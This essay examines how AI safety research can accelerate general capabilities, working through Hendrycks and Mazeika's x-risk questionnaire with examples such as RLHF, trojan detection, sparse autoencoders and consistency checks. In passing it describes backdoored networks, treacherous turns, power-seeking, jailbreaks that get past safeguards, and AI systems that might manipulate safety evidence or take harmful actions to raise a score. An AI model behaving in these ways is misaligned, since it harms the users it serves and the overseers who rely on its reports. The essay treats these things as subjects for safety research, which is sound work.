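# Judging whether a line of AI or forecasting research raises AI risk by advancing general capabilities

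## What a capabilities externality is, and the questionnaire used to look for one

A capabilities externality is a gain in the general abilities of AI systems that arises as a side effect of research with another aim, usually safety. Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that an activity brings to people who take no part in it. Here the activity is research, and the side effect is AI that reasons, plans, predicts or writes code better. Many people in AI safety worry about this because they think more capable systems could pose an existential risk (x-risk), meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. On that view, a research line (a continuing body of work on one problem or method) can reduce one danger while bringing several others closer.

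The worry extends to forecasting research. Some groups build AI systems that estimate the probabilities of world events, hoping to help leaders make better decisions, but prediction is useful for nearly everything. Others study how fast AI will advance, and a forecast of rapid progress can attract money to AI.

The best-known dispute over such a side effect concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced an early version, built with DeepMind's safety team, as a step towards safe AI. Normally a programmer writes a goal function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, but getting a complex goal slightly wrong can produce dangerous behaviour. With the new algorithm, a person instead picked the better of two proposed behaviours, and the algorithm inferred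 the goal from those choices.

Developers later applied the same idea to language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons, and in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) he defended that work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total. He also thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF.

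In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one commenter said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT brought in about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI money. Another participant compared the $10 billion with a total of $200–500 billion, a rise of 2 to 5 per cent, and estimated that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Both estimates were guesses about ChatGPT as a product, of which RLHF was one ingredient.

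Much of the disagreement is about the counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened, and when, without the research. Christiano thought it increasingly certain that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic answered that in that case the safety work had achieved nothing either. The reply was that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner. That is fair, but it applies equally to the harms of the research.

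### The balance between safety and capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" to mean things like a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its decision-making in typical environments. The definition is limited to typical cases because of the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every task that mathematics can define. General capabilities help with most of the tasks people care about, unlike a narrow skill such as spotting a corrupted file.

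They explain the externality with a chart that has general capabilities on one axis and a safety metric on the other. A researcher who starts from model A and wants a better safety score could produce model B, which raises the safety score and leaves general capabilities unchanged (Δs > 0, Δc = 0), or model C, which raises both (Δs > 0, Δc > 0). Here Δs is the change in the safety score and Δc is the change in general capabilities. Model C's Δc is the capabilities externality. If a paper reports only the safety score, readers can't tell B from C.

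C is safer by the chosen metric and more useful too, but the metric covers only one part of safety, and the extra intelligence affects all the rest in both directions. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. A very strong AI might help people make wiser decisions, or people might lose control of it. Following a distinction in moral philosophy, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. They do not claim that capabilities are bad, only that it is unknown whether C's total effect is beneficial or harmful, whereas B is more clearly an improvement.

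Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore turn to the safety–capabilities balance, which is how far safety has advanced relative to general capabilities. Research improves the balance when safety gains more than it would have by default. The default matters because some safety scores rise without safety research. Image classifiers, for example, tend to get better at detecting anomalous inputs as their ordinary accuracy improves, so a better anomaly score may only reflect a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they add "so to speak", and the ratio shouldn't be calculated because the two quantities have no common unit. In practice, they recommend measuring a method's effect on both a safety metric and general benchmarks.

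Pursuing some safety goals itself advances general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of using RLHF to train language models on user preferences over a wide range of tasks, which rewards general intelligence because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness is a mixed case. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, by reporting its confidence more accurately (calibration), or by stating what it holds to be true (honesty). Knowing more is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

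Some researchers say that safety work must advance capabilities, because some long-term problems can only be studied in systems that reason better. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for others to supply better models. This seems right for one researcher choosing a project. It is less convincing for a whole field that has to show its methods work on the newest models, although using a strong model is different from making one stronger. Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to teams that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives, saying that a lasting lead over the whole field is highly doubtful and that the resources might do more good in safety research.

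When Hendrycks and Mazeika write that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose idea is twenty years older than their paper. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that governments can rarely fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that means developing vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons. He counted developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them. Model C closely resembles that neutral case.

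Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, and did not conclude that people should hold AI back. He reasoned that superintelligence could help with other risks and that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. So a reader can accept differential development and still welcome a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika's caution follows from Bostrom's principle only with the further premise that safety research can make good use of the time before very strong AI arrives. A reviewer who rejects that premise will read every answer on the questionnaire differently.

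### The x-risk sheet

The questionnaire, called the x-risk sheet, is in an appendix to the same paper, published in June 2022. It is meant to help researchers analyse how their own safety papers affect existential risk. It has fifteen items in three parts. Items 1 to 8 cover the work's long-term impact on advanced AI, items 9 to 14 cover the safety–capabilities balance, and item 15 is open-ended. Seven items require a written answer and eight require a tick.

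| Item | Name on the sheet | What the authors consider | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | How the work should reduce existential risk | Prose |
| 2 | Direct Effects | Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes it reduces | Prose |
| 3 | Diffuse Effects | Which contributing factors it changes indirectly | Prose |
| 4 | What's at Stake? | A scenario in which it could prevent sudden mass death | Prose |
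| 5 | Result Fragility | Strong theoretical assumptions, no leading-edge test, or sensitivity to settings | Tick |
| 6 | Problem Difficulty | Whether AI could ever clearly beat people at the task | Tick if implausible |
| 7 | Human Unreliability | Dependence on handcrafting, expert supervision or reliable people | Tick |
| 8 | Competitive Pressures | A strong trade-off against capability or economic value | Tick |
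| 9 | Overview | Why safety gains more than general capabilities do | Prose |
| 10 | Red Teaming | A way in which the work could hasten capabilities or x-risks | Prose |
| 11 | General Tasks | Progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | Tick |
| 12 | General Goals | Help towards general prediction, reasoning, planning and the like | Tick |
| 13 | Correlation With General Aptitude | Whether cognitive ability or education predicts the skill in people | Tick |
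| 14 | Safety via Capabilities | Safety gains that come with, or from, other capability gains | Tick |
| 15 | Other | Clarifications and uncertainties | Prose |

Only four of the eight tick boxes, those for items 11 to 14, concern spillover, so the number of boxes ticked doesn't measure how much a paper advances capabilities. The other four, for fragility, problem difficulty, human unreliability and competitive pressures, concern whether the safety benefit will last, which depends on whether the result will hold up, whether a later AI would solve the problem anyway, and whether developers will keep using the method when it has drawbacks for them.

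Item 8 causes the most confusion, because its wording mentions general capabilities. A tick there means that the method comes at the expense of capabilities, which is the reverse of an externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in a sample sheet for adversarial training, which makes a neural network more robust by training it on worst-case alterations of its inputs. The technique lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive. They cite these drawbacks under item 9 as evidence that the technique improves the balance, and they tick item 8 because of the same drawbacks, since most people who build image classifiers do without the technique. RLHF has the opposite profile. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep it, but item 12 lists helpfulness and executing clear instructions among the general goals. A research line can have either problem, and the remedies differ.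 A regulator might get an expensive safety method adopted by requiring it, but that would do nothing about spillover into general capabilities.

The prose items at the start draw on ordinary risk analysis. For item 2, Hendrycks and Mazeika use the schematic equation

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

in which the multiplication sign stands only for interaction. A driver reduces the hazard of a crash by going slower, the exposure by choosing safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. In AI, research on robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and alignment (making the system's own goals and conduct less dangerous) reduces the hazard. They also consider dividing the product by the ability to cope. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so that divisor can be zero and the risk has no upper limit.

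The questionnaire includes item 3 because modern accident analysts have largely stopped looking for a single root cause. Safety culture, the cost of safety features and pressure to ship quickly all contribute to accidents, and a rule that every paper must fix a specific failure would exclude work on them. But the indirect benefits of such work are easy to claim and hard to check. Reviewers who credit a paper with improving safety culture should also count the indirect harm it may do by drawing money or talent into capabilities. Item 4 is meant to separate research that could avert a catastrophe from research that is merely beneficial.

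The first of three rules for using the sheet is that no single answer decides whether the work reduces existential risk. All five sample sheets in the appendix have at least one tick, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika present all five papers as reducing risk. Only one of the five, on anomaly detection, has a tick in items 11 to 14, for item 13. The samples therefore don't show a reviewer how to judge the hard case, a paper with several spillover ticks and a serious safety benefit. There is also no formula for adding up the ticks.

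The second rule is to leave a box empty if it does not apply. An empty box can therefore mean "no" or "not applicable", and a reader can tell which only if the authors explain under item 15, as the sample sheets often do. In the template that Hendrycks and Mazeika provide for pasting into a paper, most of the boxes are already crossed, so a stray cross may be an oversight.

The third rule is that the paper's authors fill in the sheet. They know the work best, but they have the most to gain from a favorable result. Item 10 is meant to offset this by making them argue against themselves, but the sheet doesn't require a serious attempt. In the sample sheet for a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, the answer to item 10 is "N/A".

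Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of safety problems worth working on includes using machine learning to help political leaders judge and decide, and they imagine systems that forecast geopolitical events better than any person. They mark the area as tentative and say it would be less fruitful if its capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid. In the same year, the paper on Autocast, a dataset for testing AI systems on forecasting questions, included a completed x-risk sheet for that work.

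## Whether the claimed benefit rests on fragile results or on human reliability

Items 11 to 14 of the x-risk sheet address capabilities spillover most directly, but the earlier items also matter for judging it. If the safety result fails, the gain in general capabilities remains, with no benefit to offset it. The reviewer should therefore first identify exactly what the authors claim, then check whether the claim would hold up with newer models, different settings and ordinary human error.

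### Stating the benefit

For item 1, Hendrycks and Mazeika want a short case for how the work reduces existential risk, and they suggest adding likely objections or what would change the authors' minds. They also describe several ways today's research can affect later systems. A good benchmark can turn a vague worry into a problem that many teams work on. Early work can set habits that are hard to change later, and they cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Research can also make a safety feature cheaper, or leave a tested method ready for a crisis. A convincing answer to item 1 explains how the work would do one of these things.

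For item 2, which covers direct effects, authors can use the risk equation (hazard × exposure × vulnerability) to say which factor their work changes. "Hazard" means both how severe and how common a danger is.

The equation deals with one hazard at a time. To get a total, analysts weight the risk from each hazard by its probability and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(h) × Risk(h)

where h stands for each hazard in turn. The sum explains how a real safety benefit can go together with a net loss. A method that makes a model harder to hijack lowers the term for hijacking. If the same method also makes the model a better planner, the terms for weapons design or power-seeking may rise. Nobody has reliable numbers for these terms, but writing them down helps a reviewer notice which hazards the authors left out.

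The indirect benefits under item 3 count partly because causes in a complex system often feed back into one another. Pressure to ship can lead a team to cut inspections, which hides faults, and the lack of visible faults then seems to justify the schedule. Research that weakens such a loop reduces risk even if it fixes no particular failure. An answer that only lists "safety culture" is not enough, because the reviewer needs a mechanism to check. For example, better monitoring tools can reduce alarm fatigue, in which operators see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

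In a weak set of answers, a researcher might argue that the method makes AI more reliable, that reliable AI is safer, and that safer AI could prevent a catastrophe. Each step is plausible, but the same argument would apply to almost any improvement to a neural network.

The sample sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on trojans, is much stronger because a reader who disagrees can tell which step to dispute. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hendrycks and Mazeika name the future hazard as hidden functionality, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. They explain that the method detects trojans using only a small set of clean examples, reconstructs a trigger, and removes the behaviour even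 when the reconstructed trigger differs from the original. They acknowledge that the benefit could fail because today's trojans may be very different from hidden functionality in advanced AI, but they think there is at least some chance that the work will transfer.

Item 4, on what is at stake, is harder to answer well. In the *Neural Cleanse* sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika start with trojans in self-driving cars, which could kill people on a small scale, and extend the argument to treacherous turns, which could kill many. In their example, an attacker uses a trojan to bypass the safety locks on a drug design service and design biological weapons. The scenario is specific, but it depends on a malicious attacker, whereas their main claim is about hidden functionality in the AI itself. Reviewers should check that items 1 and 4 describe the same danger.

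Authors can also decline to make a claim, which is more useful to a reviewer than a stretched one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether AI systems contradict themselves on questions whose true answers nobody can check. Its entry under direct effects is "Not applicable", because the tests detect unsafe systems but do not make any system safer.

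### Three ways a result can be fragile

Authors tick item 5, Result Fragility, if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, or are highly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose rather than values the system learns).

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask this question because plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning, so an untested one has fairly low expected value, and because fragile research is less likely to influence how people build AI. In an appendix they add that people usually discover what matters in a complex system by experimenting with it, and that quick experiments weed out bad ideas early. They accept that philosophical work without experiments can clarify goals and point out failures that nobody has seen yet. So a tick in item 5 should count less against a paper that warns of a possible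 failure than against one that proposes a fix.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, answered item 5 unusually frankly. They studied RLHF in cases where the people giving feedback, called teachers, know some parts of a task better than others. Their work assumes that teachers are "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of a teacher preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

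P(A over B) = e^(β·r(A)) / (e^(β·r(A)) + e^(β·r(B)))

Here r(A) is the true value of behaviour A, and β measures the teacher's reliability. When β is 0 the teacher picks at random, and when β is large the teacher picks the better behaviour almost every time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on which behaviours the teacher is comparing, so that a teacher can have more expertise in some areas than in others.

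This is a strong assumption, because for any positive β the teacher is always more likely to be right than wrong. Real people can be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. If such errors are common, findings based on the formula may not carry over to real feedback.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman also conceded the other two weaknesses. Their tasks were unrealistically simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, which they chose because earlier benchmarks had used them. They set the hyperparameters "somewhat arbitrarily". Their main experiment compared choosing teachers at random with always choosing the most expert teacher, averaged over five training runs. Always choosing the most expert teacher raised the score on a walking task from 259 to 890, with standard deviations of 186 and 95, which is a clear difference.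 On the pole task it raised the score from 396 to 756, but the standard deviations were 338 and 334. With that much variation over five runs, different settings could plausibly change the size of the gap.

Sometimes one finding in a paper depends on the model's settings and another does not. Fluri and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail in 1,560 cases, then made each defendant's record slightly better or worse and looked for decisions that moved in the wrong direction. They found 78 inconsistent cases at temperature 0 and 21 at temperature 0.5, where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. The model contradicted itself at both settings, but the rate differed almost fourfold. A reviewer should work out which of the two findings the safety claim depends on.

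The *Neural Cleanse* sheet gives a model answer to item 5. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave the box empty because the evaluation covered five research datasets and numerous attack settings, the results were not overly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they did not rest on strong theoretical assumptions. They add that the method may not work against every attack, though the broad approach does not depend on the type of attack. A reader can check these claims against the paper. The explanation is less thorough on leading-edge models. Elsewhere in the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the approach could be applied to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which suggests that the experiments had not used them.

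### What counts as leading-edge in 2026

The leading-edge condition is harder to meet now than in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. Researchers who spend six months on experiments can expect the lead to change several times before they finish.

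Many safety methods need access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models don't release. Researchers outside the big companies therefore rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or about 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. On a literal reading, nearly every university paper on model internals would get a tick.

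It makes more sense to ask whether a study used roughly the strongest models available, and whether the result held as models became stronger. Fluri and colleagues checked the second point using Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people do. They looked for cases where the engine gave very different ratings to equivalent positions, such as a board without pawns before and after a rotation. When they gave the engine eight times as much search, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Testing at several strengths gives some idea of how a still stronger engine would behave, which a test at one strength cannot.

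Using a simple task does not automatically make a result fragile. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on "microcosms", simplified present-day problems, such as trojans, that share important features with expected future ones. They prefer these to maximally realistic problems, which may be too hard for current methods. The reviewer has to judge whether the simplification removed what makes the real problem dangerous.

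Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and have a language model judge it or choose an action. But people also use language models as agents, inside software that feeds them emails and files and carries out their commands. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour, because an agent has to find the relevant facts in messy information and has far more possible actions than a short list offers. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. If they are right, a test can use the newest model and still fail the leading-edge condition because its task is too simplified.

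### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders are a recent example of a promising method that did worse than expected. Researchers train these separate neural networks to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise. Safety researchers hoped to use these features to see what a model was representing, including things that did not appear in its answers.

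*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* noted that few early studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods. Most had used proxy measures, such as how accurately the features could reconstruct the model's activity.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more practical test. They compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The probes performed better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result and partly because of parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

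Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but no combination of the two consistently beat combinations of the simpler methods alone. Sparse autoencoders also seemed promising for spotting poor-quality datasets and spurious correlations, until the researchers got similar results without them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team at Google DeepMind now prioritises work that it can validate on today's models. He cited a case at Anthropic in which simple steering of a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

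Kantamneni et al. could not rule out that sparse autoencoders help on other tasks, and the blogger agarriga defends further work on them in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. The post discusses a 2025 paper by Heap and others, who found that sparse autoencoders with automatically written feature labels seemed to work just as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones. This seems to count strongly against the method, since a random network has not learned any concepts, but agarriga thinks the fault probably lies with the automatic labelling, which should improve as AI gets better at writing specific descriptions.

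Item 5 might not have caught the problem. A team could apply sparse autoencoders to a large, recent model, with stable settings and modest assumptions, and leave the box empty in good faith. The missing evidence was a comparison with the simplest alternative on a task people care about. Reviewers should look for that comparison even though the sheet doesn't require it.

### Dependence on people

Authors tick item 7, Human Unreliability, if their approach strongly depends on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain this item with two maxims.

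The concern about handcrafted features comes from the Bitter Lesson, computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods exploiting growing computing power tend, in the long run, to beat methods that build in human knowledge of the task. If he is right, a learned safety method will probably outperform one made of hand-written rules about what dangerous behaviour looks like. But some handcrafted rules should remain useful. For example, Fluri and colleagues test whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, and that rule will apply to any future model.

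The concern about human reliability comes from Gilb's law, which they quote as "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." Their own measure, "nines of reliability", gives a way to see its force. If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A supervisor who catches 99 per cent of an AI system's dangerous actions has two nines of reliability. Without other safeguards, about ten of every thousand dangerous actions will get through. A second supervisor of the same quality would raise reliability to four nines only if the two make their mistakes independently. People with the same training who read the same persuasive output will tend to miss the same things.

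Taken literally, the law would rule out most safety practice. For item 3, Hendrycks and Mazeika list inspection, operating procedures and giving decisions to staff with relevant expertise among the factors that contribute to safety, and all of these depend on people. It is more sensible to treat a tick in item 7 as a drawback whose seriousness depends on what happens when someone makes a mistake.

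Whether a method rests on human reliability depends on when it needs people. *Jiminy Cricket* is a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. People labelled the moral character of actions throughout the games, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the methods rely on human-made environments and data. Their sample sheet for it still leaves item 7, on human reliability, unchecked because the methods don't depend on human reliability during operation.

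The distinction is reasonable because people who label data in advance can take their time and check each other's work, while someone monitoring a running system may be tired, hurried or slower than the AI. But the wording of item 7 also covers handcrafted features, and labels that people wrote into the games by hand seem to qualify. Other authors have applied the question differently.

| Work | What people provide | When | Answer to item 7 |
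|---|---|---|---|
| *Jiminy Cricket* | Moral labels for actions in the games | Before the method runs | Empty, with a reason |
| Fluri and colleagues | Most of the consistency tests | Before the method runs | Tick, with a reason |
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Judgements of the AI's behaviour | During training | Written answer, no tick |

Fluri and colleagues' method depends on people in much the same way as *Jiminy Cricket* does, yet they ticked the box. They added that future work could generate tests automatically, which seems credible because their own study was already partly automatic. They wrote a few rules for chess, and a program applied them to hundreds of thousands of positions.

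Daniels-Koch and Freedman show the limits of asking only whether a method needs people while it runs. An RLHF system can run without its teachers once training is over, so by the *Jiminy Cricket* standard the human-reliability box could stay unchecked. But the teachers' preferences still shape the model's behaviour. Reviewers should therefore ask whether somebody would notice a human error before it did harm. Errors in a list of labels are fairly easy to find, but a subtle bias in thousands of preference judgements may show up only in the finished system's behaviour.

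### Signs of a lenient answer

An empty box for item 5 with no explanation deserves suspicion. Item 5 is the only tick box that starts out empty in Hendrycks and Mazeika's template, so authors who overlook it get the favorable answer by default. All five of their sample sheets leave it empty, and only the *Neural Cleanse* sheet includes a reason. Another of the five covers *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which proves results about ideal agents in simplified mathematical worlds. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe its assumptions as weak, which answers the concern about theory. But the paper includes no demonstration on a leading-edge model, and trained systems are not ideal agents. A tick, or a sentence on why the condition does not apply, would have been fairer.

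Reviewers should also compare item 5 with the benefit claimed under item 1, because a paper's experiments sometimes don't test that benefit. Fluri and colleagues present solid evidence that models contradict themselves, and they leave item 5 empty. But the benefit they hope for, detecting deceptive AI, also depends on the assumption that lying consistently is harder for an AI system than reporting honestly, which their experiments do not test. Hendrycks and Mazeika also leave item 5 empty in the sheet for adversarial training, though they concede under item 1 that the kind of input change the method guards against may not be relevant to the risk they have in mind.

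For item 7, one warning sign is an answer that presents the weakness as a merit. Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote that human unreliability supports their conclusions, since they set out to show that teachers are not equally reliable. It does support their account of the problem, but their remedy, choosing the most expert teacher, requires the algorithm to know how expert each teacher is. They acknowledge that this is not feasible with real people. Their experiments used four simulated teachers whose expertise they had defined themselves.

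Another warning sign is a benefit that depends on somebody responding correctly. In their sample sheet for *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, a paper on spotting unusual inputs, Hendrycks and Mazeika leave item 7, on human reliability, empty. Yet under item 1 they explain that anomaly detection lets operators react to unexpected problems as soon as they appear, a benefit that is lost if the operator ignores the alarm.

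## Whether better AI would solve the problem anyway, and whether competition would drop the method

A safety method can pass every test and still make little lasting difference. General progress in AI may solve the same problem without it, or developers may not use it because they would have to give up too much. Items 6 and 8 of the x-risk sheet cover these two possibilities.

### Human level as the ceiling

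Authors tick item 6, Problem Difficulty, if it is implausible that any practical system could ever do markedly better than people at the task. Hendrycks and Mazeika want to identify problems that are "highly sensitive to creative destruction by a future human-level AI". Economists use "creative destruction" to mean new products replacing old ones.

If people already do a task about as well as any system could, a future human-level AI would presumably match them even if nobody had worked on that task specifically. A method developed today would then only make that result arrive sooner. But if machines could do far better than people, much of the problem would still be unsolved when human-level AI arrived, and specialised research would keep its value.

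Adversarial training gets a tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't explain why, but presumably it is because a system that saw as people do would already resist the attack. The attacker alters an image so slightly that a person still sees the same object, and the correct answer is whatever a person would say. Trojan detection gets an empty box because it requires insight into the inner workings of a neural network, which unaided people don't have even for today's networks. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that human-level AI will not automatically be able to find trojans.

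The five sample sheets answer items 6 and 8 as follows, as Hendrycks and Mazeika marked them.

| Paper | Item 6 | Reason | Item 8 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Tick | None given | Tick | Lower accuracy, slower training, harder to implement |
| *Jiminy Cricket* | Tick | People labelled every scenario, so they can avoid the harms | Empty | None given |
| Outlier exposure | Empty | Detectors could far surpass people in quality and scale | Empty | None given, though the sheet describes the method as cheap |
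| *Neural Cleanse* | Empty | Unaided people cannot find trojans | Empty | None given |
| *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* | Empty | AI might seek power far less than most people do | Tick | Like employees without ambition, such AI may be less useful |

Adversarial training is the only one with both ticks. By the logic of the two items it is the least durable of the five.

### Where item 6 can mislead

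A tick under "Problem Difficulty" means that human-level AI would solve the problem by default. The name could lead a reviewer to think it means the problem is hard, but trojan detection is very hard and gets no tick. A reviewer can avoid the confusion by rewriting each answer as a sentence stating whether human-level AI would solve the problem by default.

Rewriting the sentence often exposes a weak step in the argument. Human-level AI would have people's skills, but it would not necessarily behave decently. In the *Jiminy Cricket* games, people can avoid harmful actions because they recognise them and care about not doing them. An AI agent could recognise the same actions and take them anyway if they raised its score. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves distinguish intellectual virtues from moral ones, which counts against the box they ticked. They add that researchers could still improve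 safety on these games more than capability, and that doing so would be useful.

Progress is uneven even for skills. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy includes plans for filters, attack exercises and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic expects these defences to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons, but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". Jailbreaks differ from tiny changes to an image, but both involve searching for an input that makes the model fail, and large gains in general ability have not removed that weakness. Similarly, the chess engine that Fluri and colleagues tested plays far better than any person but still evaluates equivalent positions inconsistently.

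Item 6 also leaves out work whose value lies in the years before human-level AI. A rough way to include it is

Benefit ≈ b × (T_default − T_method) + L

where b is the benefit per year of having the method, T_method is the year it becomes usable, T_default is the year general progress would supply the same thing, and L is any benefit that remains afterwards. Suppose a method is ready in 2027 and general progress would catch up in 2032. It then provides five years of protection, possibly including the years when people are first learning to handle very capable systems. A tick in item 6 means that T_default is finite, which shrinks the benefit without cancelling it.

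L can be large when early choices are hard to undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to the early Internet, whose designers built many of its protocols without security in mind. The Internet is still less secure than it could have been, and this continues to cause harm. Adding a safety feature late in a design costs more and is sometimes infeasible, in which case developers have to release the system without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also credit early work on anomaly detection with making its methods more mature than they would otherwise be.

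If a safety project also speeds up general capabilities, this spillover moves T_default closer and shortens the gap in the formula. The project's benefit then lasts for less time, and other dangers arrive sooner. Authors who tick item 6 and also expect sizeable spillover have a weak case unless L is large.

### When models pass human experts quickly

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare each task with a future AI at human level. If general models go from below expert level to above it within a year or two, human level is only a brief stage. An unchecked box would still mean that machines could do much better than people, but no longer that this requires specialised research. Forecasting world events is a likely example, since general progress might make AI systems better than the best human forecasters.

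The reviewer should therefore ask when general progress would reach the level that safety requires, which may be below or above a person's. One piece of evidence is how successive general models score on the task without special training for it. If their scores climb steadily, as anomaly detection scores do when image classifiers become more accurate, general progress would probably solve the problem anyway. The work is less likely to become redundant if the scores stay flat while the models improve at other tasks.

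The trojan example needs a further step. People cannot find trojans unaided, but researchers built *Neural Cleanse* to find them. An AI that could do researchers' work could presumably build such a tool too. By the same reasoning, it would supersede nearly all research, so item 6 would count against nearly all of it.

This conclusion depends on whether companies can trust their AI's work. Anthropic sets a threshold at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It warns that by then AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that companies would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. A company that suspects its AI of hiding something can't rely on that AI to check.

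When the work gets done matters more than whether AI could eventually do it. Before people hand safety research over to AI, they need a trusted trojan detector or test for power-seeking to decide whether to rely on that AI. Later AI therefore cannot supersede this work. The argument is weaker for image robustness, where a person can often check the answer at a glance.

### Methods that cost their users

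Authors tick item 8, Competitive Pressures, if work towards the approach strongly trades off against raw intelligence, other general capabilities or economic value. If only one developer adopts such a method, competitors who skip it can offer a better or cheaper product. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as evidence that the method is not viable without firm regulations requiring it.

Adversarial training takes more computing than ordinary training because it adds a search. Ordinary training adjusts the network to reduce its error on each image. Adversarial training first searches, usually in several steps, for the small alteration to the image that most increases the error, then trains the network on the altered image. Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training pass, so a search of k steps multiplies the total by roughly k + 1. With seven steps, training takes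 about eight times as much computing.

A common explanation for the lower accuracy on unaltered images is that the network can no longer rely on faint patterns that help with ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to change.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet gives two accounts of how adversarial training might become more widely used. Under item 9, they hope to convince companies that the extra security is worth the drawbacks. Under item 15, they note that reducing the drawbacks is an active research field, so the benefits may eventually outweigh them, especially in safety-critical uses. The second account is easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether the drawbacks are shrinking. It also suggests that the tick is temporary, and that authors should say how large the drawbacks are now and how much smaller they would have to become.

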